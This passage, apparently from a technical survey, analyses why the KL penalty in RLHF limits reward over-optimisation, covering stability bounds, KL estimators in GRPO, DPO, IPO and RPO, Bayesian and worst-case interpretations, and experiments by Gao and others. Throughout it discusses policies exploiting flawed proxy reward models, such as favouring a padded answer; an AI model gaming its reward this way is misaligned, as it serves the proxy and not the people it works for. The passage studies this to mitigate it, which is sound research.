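The bound holds without a penalty, but it grows with training. If a Tikhonov penalty makes the loss strongly convex with constant γ, updates on shared examples bring the runs closer together, and the bound becomes 2L²/(γn) for any number of steps.

For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues assume a loss between 0 and 1 and steps that shrink at least as fast as c/t. Their bound grows roughly as T^(1 − 1/(Hc + 1))/n after T steps, where H again limits how fast the slope changes. With L, H and c all equal to 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.03 after one pass through the data and 0.28 after a hundred.

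This result can cover a policy if each example is a prompt and each step uses the exact average over responses. In practice the policy samples its responses, so two slightly different policies also train on different responses, which can push them further apart. The theorem also gives the KL penalty no special role. Weight decay, which is Tikhonov's penalty on the weights, directly reduces how much each step can separate two runs, while the KL penalty does so only where it curves upwards in the weights. Stopping early helps according to the theorem, but it also leaves the policy closer to where it started, so its benefits do not show that stability is responsible.

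### A penalty estimated from samples

Training estimates the KL penalty from the responses it samples. The obvious estimate, k1, is the log density ratio, log(π/π_ref), and another, k3, is π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref). Both have the right average, and k3 often varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimate with the right average can still give the wrong gradient.

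The cause is again that the data move with the policy. Changing the weights changes the log density ratio of each sampled response, and it also changes which responses the policy samples. The first effect averages to zero because the probabilities must sum to 1. The true gradient comes entirely from the second:

E_π[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π].

Including k1 in the reward produces this gradient because reinforcement learning already accounts for the change in sampling. Differentiating k1 directly as a loss treats the sampled responses as fixed, which leaves only the effect that averages to zero.

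Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both estimates in both positions. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The third column below treats a whole response as a single choice:

| Estimate | Position | Penalty whose gradient it follows | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | None | Sometimes unstable |
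| k3 | Reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable |

The third row helps explain the collapse. Because of the minus sign, the objective rises as the policy assigns less probability to responses that the reference gives, and KL(π_ref‖π) has no upper limit, so the objective has no maximum. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to bias and variance in the gradient. They also warn that when updates do not follow the gradient of any objective, training may be unstable even near an optimum.

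k3 is a common loss because group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, uses it. For each response, the true gradient contains the factor log(π/π_ref), whereas GRPO's contains 1 − π_ref/π. If the policy makes a response 148 times as likely as the reference does, the true factor is 5 and GRPO's is 0.99. GRPO's factor never exceeds 1, so the pull back towards the reference hardly grows as a rare response becomes common.

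The effect on over-optimisation can be large. With a penalty of β · KL(π_ref‖π), the optimal policy is π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(c − r̂(y)), where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at β = 1, this policy gives the padded answer C 62% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.53, compared with 1.3% and 1.52 under the intended penalty. A larger β helps, but no β raises the average true reward above about 1.37, whereas the intended penalty can reach about 1.59.

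This departure is the easiest to repair. Liu and colleagues prove that, when responses come from the current policy, half the squared log density ratio used as a loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward, so either can be used. If the responses come from an older policy, training must weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they found that k1 as a loss had almost the same effect as no penalty, and that the squared loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did.

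Shah and colleagues found that using the k1 estimator of KL in the reward performed better than using the k3 estimator in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain for the 7-billion-parameter model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Their reward was an automatic check of the final answer, so the experiment tests how well the penalty works as an optimisation tool, not whether it limits over-optimisation of a faulty reward model.

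### Direct preference optimisation

DPO comes closest to the learner in the classical theory. The policy generates nothing during training, and the comparisons, the loss and the reference all stay fixed. DPO writes the reward as β times the log density ratio plus β · log Z(x), and the second term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model because it is the same for every response to a prompt. If h is the log density ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, DPO minimises the average of

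−log σ(βh).

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. Inside the logistic function, β scales log density ratios to convert them into rewards, and it no longer weights an added penalty.

The difference matters for stability. With Tikhonov's penalty, a learner fits the data less closely in order to stay near the reference, and a larger λ penalises departures more heavily. In DPO with an unrestricted policy, the best attainable fit is the same at every β. If a reward difference of u fits the data best, the best-fitting policy has h = u/β, so doubling β halves h without worsening the fit. The loss has no term that keeps h small when the best-fitting u is large.

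Standard learning theory does apply to preference comparisons. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as predicting which of two responses people prefer, and bounds its error on new pairs. One part of the bound shrinks with more data and another with a larger network. A third part remains if no scoring of responses can reproduce people's preferences.

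If people prefer response A to B and B to C with a probability of about 73% each (log-odds of 1), the Bradley–Terry model implies that they prefer A to C with a probability of 88% (log-odds of 2). If the true figure is also 73%, no set of scores fits all three preferences, even though people rank the responses consistently. Wills and colleagues also point out that good predictions do not establish that the generated responses are good, since both responses in a pair can become less likely while the ratio of their probabilities moves in the right direction.

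### When preferences are deterministic

Their theory assumes that log-odds are finite, which excludes cases where people always prefer one response to the other. Azar and colleagues had identified such cases as a weakness of DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) recounts their argument that when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, DPO overfits the comparisons and ignores the KL penalty towards the reference policy.

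Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, which the reference gives equal probability, and people prefer A with probability q. DPO's loss is smallest when βh = log(q/(1 − q)), where h is now the log density ratio of A minus that of B. At q = 0.6 and β = 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time. As q approaches 1, the h that minimises the loss grows without limit. At q = 1 the loss keeps falling as h increases, so training pushes the probability of B towards zero at every β.

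This case is common in practice even when people disagree. If 60% of people would prefer A but the dataset contains only one comparison of A with B, the observed preference is 100% for A or 100% for B. A finite network that shares its weights across many prompts may not fit each label perfectly, and training may stop early, but neither limit on the fit comes from β.

Training in two stages can avoid the problem. Suppose the reward model's scores for A and B cannot differ by more than 5. The policy's log-odds are then at most 5/β, so a large enough β still keeps the policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model that could impose such a limit.

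### How a squared loss restores the penalty

Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), rewards a response by its probability of winning a comparison. It maximises the average probability that the policy's response beats one from a comparison distribution, minus β · KL(π‖π_ref). A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward stays bounded when preferences are deterministic. IPO can also learn directly from comparisons, by minimising the average of

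(h − 1/(2β))².

Multiplying the loss by β and expanding gives βh² − h plus a constant, where h is the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. The −h term drives training to increase the margin, and the βh² term is a Tikhonov penalty, with weight β, for moving it away from zero, its value under the reference.

In the two-response case the solution is h = (2q − 1)/(2β), which is finite for every q. The table gives the resulting probability of A:

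| Share who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.983 | 0.731 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.599 | above 0.999999 | 0.982 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.993 |

IPO is also stable in the classical sense in this example. With n labels for the same pair, flipping one changes the optimal h by exactly 1/(nβ), which matches the 1/(λn) dependence in the theory of estimators. Under DPO, if 99 of 100 labels favour A, flipping the remaining one moves the optimal h from a finite value to infinity.

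But the squared penalty acts only on pairs in the data. *Preference as Reward* objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so many policies minimise the loss when there are too few comparisons. Suppose the data for the three-response example compare only A and B, and every label favours B. At β = 1, IPO fixes the ratio of B to A at 0.70. Probabilities of 0.586, 0.413 and 0.001 for A, B and C satisfy this, and so do 0.006, 0.004 and 0.99. The two policies have the same loss, but their KL divergences from the reference are 0.03 and 6.8.

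This ambiguity disappears when the preferences are known exactly and the comparison distribution covers every response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO is then equivalent to a convex problem with an explicit solution, which depends on the preferences, the comparison distribution and the reference. But if the latest policy supplies the comparisons and reference for the next round, the solution changes each round. In the two-response case where everyone prefers A, each round adds 1/(2β) to A's log-odds, so ten rounds at β = 1 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.1.

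Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO, and later experiments have observed it. It can happen even with a fixed dataset, because the training loss is computed on other models' responses, while users receive the policy's own. In the three-response example, a policy can fit every comparison of A with B perfectly and still give C, the padded answer, 99% of the time.

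## Two other explanations: a Bayesian prior and a worst-case reward

Besides stability, researchers have proposed two other explanations of why the KL penalty helps. Some treat the reference policy as a Bayesian prior, which the reward then updates. Others treat the penalty as a safeguard against errors in the reward. Both explanations start from the same optimal policy as the stability argument, π_β(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β), but they imply different conditions under which the penalty protects the true reward.

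### The reference policy as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal policy π_β is a posterior of this form, with prior π_ref and likelihood exp(r̂/β). Because the penalised objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π‖π_β), training searches for the policy closest to that posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that researchers who treat control as a form of inference already knew the result.

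On this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. In the example with answers A, B and C, the fuller answer B starts out 299 times as likely as the padded answer C. The reward model scores C two points higher than B, which at β = 1 is a likelihood ratio of e², or 7.4, so B is still about 40 times as likely as C. At β = 0.25 the ratio is 7.4⁴, or 2,981, and C becomes ten times as likely as B. Dividing β by four has the same effect as seeing the same evidence four times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a similar account, in which a weak penalty amounts to treating the reward as close to certain and a strong one produces a modest update.

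Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the penalty prevents collapse onto a single response. Suppose ten responses are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09. Without a penalty, the best policy gives the response with reward 0.09 every time. At β = 0.1, it gives each response between 6% and 15% of the time. The unpenalised policy collapses even if all the rewards are correct, because the average reward is highest when the policy gives only the best response.

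Korbak and colleagues cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. They also cite a method that minimises a divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning and does about as well as training with a KL penalty. They conclude that the divergence, rather than the maximisation of reward, accounts for the success of RLHF. Their argument is reasonable for fluency and variety, but the comparison does not test what happens when the reward is wrong.

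### What the Bayesian account assumes

Bayes' rule can be applied correctly and still favour a flawed response if the reward model scores it too highly. In the rare-flaw example at β = 0.1, the flawed response has prior odds of 1 to 9,999 and a likelihood ratio of 22,026, so its posterior probability is 69%. Korbak and colleagues separate two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate it. Over-optimisation at the exact optimum is the first kind. They say that they took the reward model as given, although any reward model is a proxy that a policy can exploit.

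A Bayesian could allow for doubt about the reward, but would need a second prior, over the reward model's errors. The reference policy does not provide this prior, because it gives the probability of each response, not the probability that the response's score is wrong. Rare responses may well have less reliable scores, since labellers rarely see them, but the formula does not include this relationship. Lowering β makes the problem worse, because it counts one reward model's score several times, as if several independent judges had agreed.

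The account also gives little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues concede. They add that it doesn't explain why the average reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022. The posterior does show this relationship in a simple case. If r̂ is normally distributed under the reference policy with variance σ², the optimal policy's average reward exceeds the reference policy's by σ²/β and its divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ · √(2KL). But this is a gain in proxy reward, and the formula is the same whether or not the true reward also rises.

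### The penalty as a worst-case error

The other reading concerns errors in the reward directly. Let Δ(y) be an amount by which the reward model might overstate the quality of a response y, so that the corrected reward is r̂(y) − Δ(y). A negative Δ means that the score is too low. Consider only the errors that satisfy

β · log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 0.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula, which earlier bounded the reward model's error, gives for any Δ and any policy

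E_π[Δ] ≤ β · KL(π‖π_ref) + β · log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

For a permitted error the last term is zero or negative, so the error can lower the policy's average reward by at most β · KL(π‖π_ref). One permitted error reaches that limit, namely Δ = β · log(π/π_ref). Its average exponential under the reference is E_ref[π/π_ref] = 1, so it meets the condition, and its average under the policy is β · KL(π‖π_ref) by definition. Therefore

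min over permitted Δ of E_π[r̂ − Δ] = E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The right-hand side is the training objective. Maximising it is the same as maximising the policy's average reward under the worst permitted error.

This is an instance of convex duality, which expresses a convex function as the maximum of a family of linear ones. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a version for any convex penalty. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which reward errors are permitted, and which is worst, for the KL divergence and related penalties. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) instead starts from a set of possible rewards and derives the penalty.

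Husain and colleagues also show that the optimal penalised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward with no penalty. This result is weaker than it seems for a single choice of response, because the worst-case error at the optimal policy gives every response the same corrected reward, β · log Z, and every policy is then optimal for that reward. In the three-response example at β = 1, the error raises A's reward by 0.43 and lowers B's by 0.57 and C's by 2.57, so all three equal 1.43.

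### How large an error the penalty covers

Suppose the reward model overstates just one response, which has probability p under the reference, by an amount d. Strictly, the permitted set excludes this error, because a permitted overstatement must come with understatements elsewhere. The inequality above still gives a guarantee, however. For any error,

average true reward ≥ penalised objective − β · log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)],

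and for this error the deduction is β · log(1 + p · (e^(d/β) − 1)). When d = β · log(1/p), the deduction is at most β · log 2, or 0.07 at β = 0.1. Beyond that point, it grows almost one for one with d. So the penalty covers errors up to about β · log(1/p):

| Probability under the reference | Covered at β = 1 | Covered at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.92 |
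| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 2.07 |

In the rare-flaw example, p is 1 in 10,000 and the error is 2, more than twice what the penalty covers at β = 0.1. Covering it would take a β of about 0.22. The padded answer C, with p = 0.001 and an error of 4, follows the same pattern. At β = 1 the penalty covers 6.9, and the inequality guarantees an average true reward of at least 1.37, above the reference's 1.30. The actual average is 1.52. At β = 0.25 the penalty covers only 1.7, the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.02, and the actual average is 0.19.

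The KL penalty gives more protection against reward errors on rarer responses because the policy has to drift further to reach them, but this protection grows only with the logarithm of rarity. At β = 0.1, making a response 100 times rarer adds only 0.46 to the size of the reward error the penalty protects against.

The duality holds for every reward model, good or bad, so it cannot by itself show that the penalty works. That depends on whether the reward model's real error lies in or near the permitted set. Only π_ref and β determine that set, so the number of labels does not affect it. The set also excludes errors that overstate the average reward of π_ref, the model developers started with, so the explanation assumes that the reward model does not make them.

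A policy also has no unique set of permitted reward errors. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for randomness, gives the same optimal policy as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, because the two objectives differ by a constant. Yet Brekelmans and colleagues show that with the entropy bonus, the worst-case error can only raise rewards. The errors a policy counts as robust to therefore depend on which objective value is used as the benchmark.

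### The same reading of Tikhonov's penalty

Tikhonov regularisation also has a worst-case interpretation, which predates the one for policies. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) considered problems in which the matrix A and the measurements b are known only to within some bound. They minimised the largest misfit the bound allows and interpreted the result as a form of Tikhonov regularisation.

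The simplest case has an error matrix E in A alone, with a size of at most ρ. A theorem in Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, implies that

max over E of ‖(A + E)x − b‖ = ‖Ax − b‖ + ρ‖x‖.

The left side cannot exceed the right, by the triangle inequality, and an E that lengthens the misfit without changing its direction attains the bound. The penalty here is the distance from zero rather than its square. But unless x or the misfit is zero, the minimiser is also a Tikhonov solution, with λ = ρ‖Ax − b‖/‖x‖.

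Random errors in A produce the squared penalty directly. If A has m rows and each entry has an independent error with mean zero and variance s², the average squared misfit is ‖Ax − b‖² + m · s² · ‖x‖². In the earlier problem with A = diag(1, 0.01), a penalty weight of λ = 0.01 corresponds to errors with a standard deviation of about 0.07. This is about seven times the entry linking the second unknown to its measurement, so the regularised solution almost ignores that measurement.

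The KL penalty and Tikhonov's penalty have something in common besides stability. Each can be written as the most damage that an error in the problem's inputs could do, which is zero at the reference. They differ in two ways. First, Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that in regression the equivalence between penalty and worst case holds only for suitable combinations of loss and error set, whereas for policies it is always exact because the average reward is linear in the reward. Second, El Ghaoui and Lebret can compute the penalty weight from a known bound on the measurement errors. Developers have no such bound on a reward model's errors, so they cannot set β this way.

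### A worst case that depends on the labels

A more useful worst case would permit large errors only where the labels leave room for them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, build this in by solving

max over π, min over r: η · E[r(y) − r(y₀)] − ηβ · KL(π‖π_ref) + L(r).

Here y comes from the policy and y₀ from a fixed baseline, such as the responses that labellers chose. L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward r on the comparisons, and η is a small weight. The inner minimisation finds a reward under which the policy scores low relative to the baseline. A reward that contradicts many labels has a high L(r), so the labels limit how low the policy can score.

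This problem is hard to solve for a language model, so Liu and colleagues swap the order and minimise over r last. For a fixed r, the best policy has the usual closed form. As in DPO, inverting it removes r and leaves a single quantity to minimise over policies:

DPO loss + ηβ · E[−log π(y₀)].

The added term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses, and the resulting method is called regularised preference optimisation (RPO). In Liu and colleagues' example, a dataset contains one label, which marks the best of three responses as preferred to the middling one. A policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving the worst response, which is absent from the data, half the time, whereas a policy trained with RPO always gives the best response.

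Their theorem concerns the original max–min problem and the true reward J. With n comparisons, rewards between 0 and R, and both η and β of order 1/√n, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, with high probability and for any comparator π̃,

J(π̃) − J(π̂) ≤ [0.61 · (1 + e^R)² · (K² + 1) · ι + KL(π̃‖π_ref)] / √n.

K measures how much larger a reward's error can be on the comparator's responses than on the labelled pairs, and ι grows with the variety of rewards that the reward model can represent. As with χPO, the labelled pairs need to cover only the comparator's responses well. The constants are large. Even with 60,000 comparisons, R = 1, K = 1 and ι = 3, the first term is 0.21, and ι would be far larger than 3 for a neural network.

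The KL penalty provides little of the protection in this theorem. At n = 60,000 its weight is about 0.004, which on its own would offset an error of only 0.04 on a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Liu and colleagues include the penalty mainly because it allows the swap and the closed form. They also argue that β in DPO only rescales each example's gradient, whereas the imitation term changes its direction.

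### The objection to the swap

The guarantee carries over to RPO only if the order of maximisation and minimisation does not matter. Liu and colleagues prove that the order does not matter if, for any weighted average of two rewards in the class, some reward in the class does at least as well in the inner minimisation under every policy. A convex class meets this condition because it contains all such averages. RPO represents each reward by its optimal policy, so the condition becomes one on the network's policies, and Huang and colleagues object that real language models do not meet it.

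Their counterexample with one safe response and two rare ones shows where convexity matters. The class contains only two rewards, and a different rare response scores highest under each. A policy that must do well under both gives the safe response. But a learner that settles on one reward before choosing the policy may pick the wrong one and, when β is small, nearly always give a worthless response. Adding the average of the two rewards to the class would fix this. With 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, the learner would choose the average, and its policy would give the safe response 99.8% of the time.

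It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Liu and colleagues note that the class of all Lipschitz functions is convex, so a very flexible reward model might come close to meeting the condition.

Their experiments compare RPO with DPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last row gives the win rate against a version of GPT-4, adjusted for length:

| Measure | RPO, Mistral | DPO, Mistral | RPO, Gemma | DPO, Gemma |
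|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the starting model | 79.0% | 77.3% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

RPO is slightly ahead in every row. In direct comparisons it beat DPO 56% of the time on the Mistral model and 54% on the Gemma model. With 150 prompts each, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. Liu and colleagues also report that RPO kept the chosen responses more likely during training, which they take as a sign of less over-optimisation. But the added loss directly trains the model to do this, so it would have happened even if over-optimisation were unchanged.

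### Telling the explanations apart

All three accounts share one formula for the optimal policy, so they agree about what the policy does for a given reward, reference and β. An experiment can separate them only by changing the conditions and checking whether the penalty still helps:

| Change | Stability | Bayesian prior | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is exactly right | Penalty only costs reward | Penalty still preserves variety | Penalty only costs reward |
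| Many more labels, same shared error | Benefit nearly vanishes | No prediction | Benefit remains |
| Flawed response 100 times commoner under the reference, same scores | Bound unchanged | Its odds rise 100-fold | Covered error falls by β · log 100 |

Training on automatic checks of the final answer is fairly close to the first row. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Yu and colleagues dropped the KL term when training models to produce long chains of reasoning, and argued that a large divergence is harmless if the reasoning improves. This fits the view that the penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward. It does not refute the Bayesian account, which makes predictions about variety rather than the average score.

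The second row could be tested much as Anthropic did in 2022, by scoring a policy with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. If stability is the whole explanation, the second model should on average reveal all of the first model's overstatement, whereas on the worst-case account it may reveal very little.

The third row gives the sharpest contrast. In the rare-flaw example at β = 0.2, the policy gives the flawed response 1.5% of the time. If the reference gave it once in 100 replies instead of once in 10,000, with the same scores, the policy would give it 60% of the time. The stability bound, ‖r − r′‖_∞/β, would be the same in both cases because it does not depend on the reference. An experimenter testing this would have to hold the reward model fixed, because labellers would see the flaw more often and might correct its score.

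*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients during training, and finds that this works significantly better when the reward model is weak. The gradient penalty needs no reference policy, so resisting over-optimisation does not require a prior. But the result does not establish the stability account, because the paper attributes part of the benefit to training in a region where the reward model is more accurate.

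## What experiments on the KL penalty show

If the KL penalty works by making the policy stable, experiments should show two things. When two training runs end up equally far from the reference policy, the one with the larger β should earn more true reward, because the penalty would do more than limit distance. Over-optimisation should also be worst where policies trained on different samples of preference data differ most.

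The results of the best-known test of the prediction about β contradicted it. Almost no experiments have directly tested the prediction about resampled data, although several are relevant to it.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

In the experiment that most later work builds on, Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using two methods: reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They set β to zero in all but one of their experiments, so their well-known curves show over-optimisation without a KL penalty.

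They measured distance as d = √KL(π‖π_ref) and set the reference's gold reward to zero. A simple formula with two positive constants, a and b, fitted the gold reward for each method. The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero:

| Method | Gold reward | Peak | Gold reward returns to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b·d) | d = a/(2b) | At 4 times the peak's KL |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·log d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | At 7.4 times the peak's KL |

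The formula for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, for example, the gold reward peaks at 0.74, at a KL divergence of about 55. Lowering b to 0.075 roughly doubles the peak to 1.51 and moves it to a divergence of about 403. The formula cannot hold very close to the reference, because its slope grows without limit there. Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n formula more strictly. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

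In reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxy reward models, because b fell smoothly as the proxy grew while a single value of a fitted every size. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data. They attribute the effect of random noise to the difference between a and the slope of the proxy reward. If they are right, the errors limited by stability make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, while other errors make it fall.

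More comparisons helped too. The researchers suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss by being larger or by training on more data, and found weak evidence for this. A large model trained on few comparisons probably makes more errors that depend on the particular sample, while a small model trained on many probably makes more errors that any sample would produce. Equal robustness would suggest that this difference matters little, which would be a problem for the stability account.

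Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both.

### Adding the penalty

In the remaining experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several values of β. A larger β made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence from the reference, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without a penalty. The researchers therefore compare the penalty's effect on gold reward to early stopping, which means ending training before the reward has stopped rising.

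At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score, so the gap between the two was wider. The higher proxy score makes sense because the optimal policy under the KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference. Without a penalty, training can also move the policy away from the reference in ways that do not affect the reward, and the penalty discourages these changes.

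This contradicts the prediction that a larger β gives more true reward at the same distance from the reference. The evidence comes from one experiment with one policy size and mostly default settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits each update, which slows the drift from the reference even when β is zero. Gao and colleagues say this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and that they do not know why.

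### Why stopping early can replace the penalty

In an idealised form of training, the match between early stopping and the KL penalty is exact. Natural-gradient training moves the policy in whatever direction raises the reward fastest for a given small KL divergence. With infinitely small steps and no penalty, each response's probability changes at the rate

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) · (r̂(y) − E_π[r̂]).

Responses that score above the policy's current average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. For any two responses, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities therefore grows at a constant rate, equal to the difference in their rewards. Starting from the reference, the policy at time t is

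π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(t · r̂(y)),

which is the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1/t. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for decisions with many steps, where the divergence counts each situation according to how often the policy reaches it.

Adding a penalty to this kind of training does not change the path. The log ratio of two probabilities, measured relative to the reference, now grows at a rate equal to the reward difference minus β times the log ratio itself. Solving this equation gives

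π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(u · r̂(y)), with u = (1 − e^(−βt))/β.

The policy passes through the same distributions as before, only more slowly, and stops at u = 1/β. The table shows both kinds of run for the three-response example, in which the proxy overrates the padded answer C:

| Training time | KL, no penalty | True reward, no penalty | KL, β = 0.5 | True reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
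| 1 | 0.14 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.55 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 6.04 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.59 |
| No limit | 6.91 | 0 | 0.87 | 1.55 |

The penalised run ends exactly where the unpenalised run was at time 2. A plot of true reward against KL divergence would show the same curve for every β, as Gao and colleagues found for gold reward. Their proxy rewards did not fall on a single curve, so real PPO training does not follow the ideal path exactly.

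A policy stopped at time t is the optimal policy for β = 1/t, so early stopping makes it as stable as the penalty does. In both cases, changing the reward by at most Δ on every response changes the policy's probabilities by at most tΔ in total. Gao and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against any special benefit from the penalty term, but it cannot separate the benefit of stability from the benefit of staying close to the reference.

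### Early stopping and ridge regression

Early stopping has also long been used as a substitute for Tikhonov's penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace it back to work on ill-posed problems in the 1970s and compare it with ridge regression, the statistical version of Tikhonov regularisation. For least squares, the two methods match closely but not exactly.

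Let s measure how strongly the data determine one direction of the solution. In the earlier inverse problem with a diagonal matrix, s is the square of the matrix entry. Starting from zero, ridge regression moves the solution a fraction s/(s + λ) of the way to the unpenalised answer. Gradient descent with very small steps, stopped at time t, moves it a fraction 1 − e^(−ts). With t = 1/λ, the fractions are:

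| Strength s | Ridge regression | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1λ | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| λ | 50% | 63% |
| 10λ | 91% | 99.995% |

Both methods leave the solution near its starting point in directions where the data are weak. No choice of t makes the fractions equal in every direction, but the difference has little effect on the error. Ali and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the early-stopped solution is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. When the error is also averaged over possible true solutions and each method uses its best setting, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22.

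For policies, early stopping matches the KL penalty exactly because the average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and natural-gradient training measures its steps with the same divergence as the penalty. In regression, the misfit term is curved, so a penalty and a time limit give slightly different solutions. The KL penalty's resemblance to Tikhonov regularisation therefore extends to early stopping, where the match is closer than the stability argument requires.

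### When the penalty does more than stop training early

Later experiments have varied β with other algorithms. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a method that learns the value of each possible next token. On a summarisation dataset and a dialogue dataset, the two methods traced nearly the same curve of reward against KL divergence as the penalty weight β changed. We would expect this if both approximate the same optimum. However, the reward came from a reward model rather than a gold model, so the result is not evidence about over-optimisation.

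He and colleagues swept β on three datasets and found a better trade-off when the penalty pulled the policy towards a blend of the original and latest policies. But for their own method they plotted the blended penalty instead of the divergence from the original policy. This penalty is smaller whenever the policy is closer to its latest version than to the original, so some of the apparent advantage may come from the measurement.

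Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the route matters in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model to supply the labels and judge the results. Some runs kept the reference fixed, and others periodically reset it to the current policy. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%. They also raised the win rates of two of the other three models, by 8 and 16 points, but made no real difference to the last.

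As shown earlier, a run with i rounds at β has the same exact optimum as a single run at β/i. If only the optimum mattered, lowering β would work as well as resetting the reference. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of β values for the 1-billion-parameter model, and none reached the gold reward of the runs with resets.

They attribute the difference to the shape of the reward around the policy. Late in each period between resets, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and small random changes to the network's weights lowered the reward by less. At the same time, the reward model became better at predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's own responses. The flatter reward is a kind of stability, but to changes in the weights rather than in the data.

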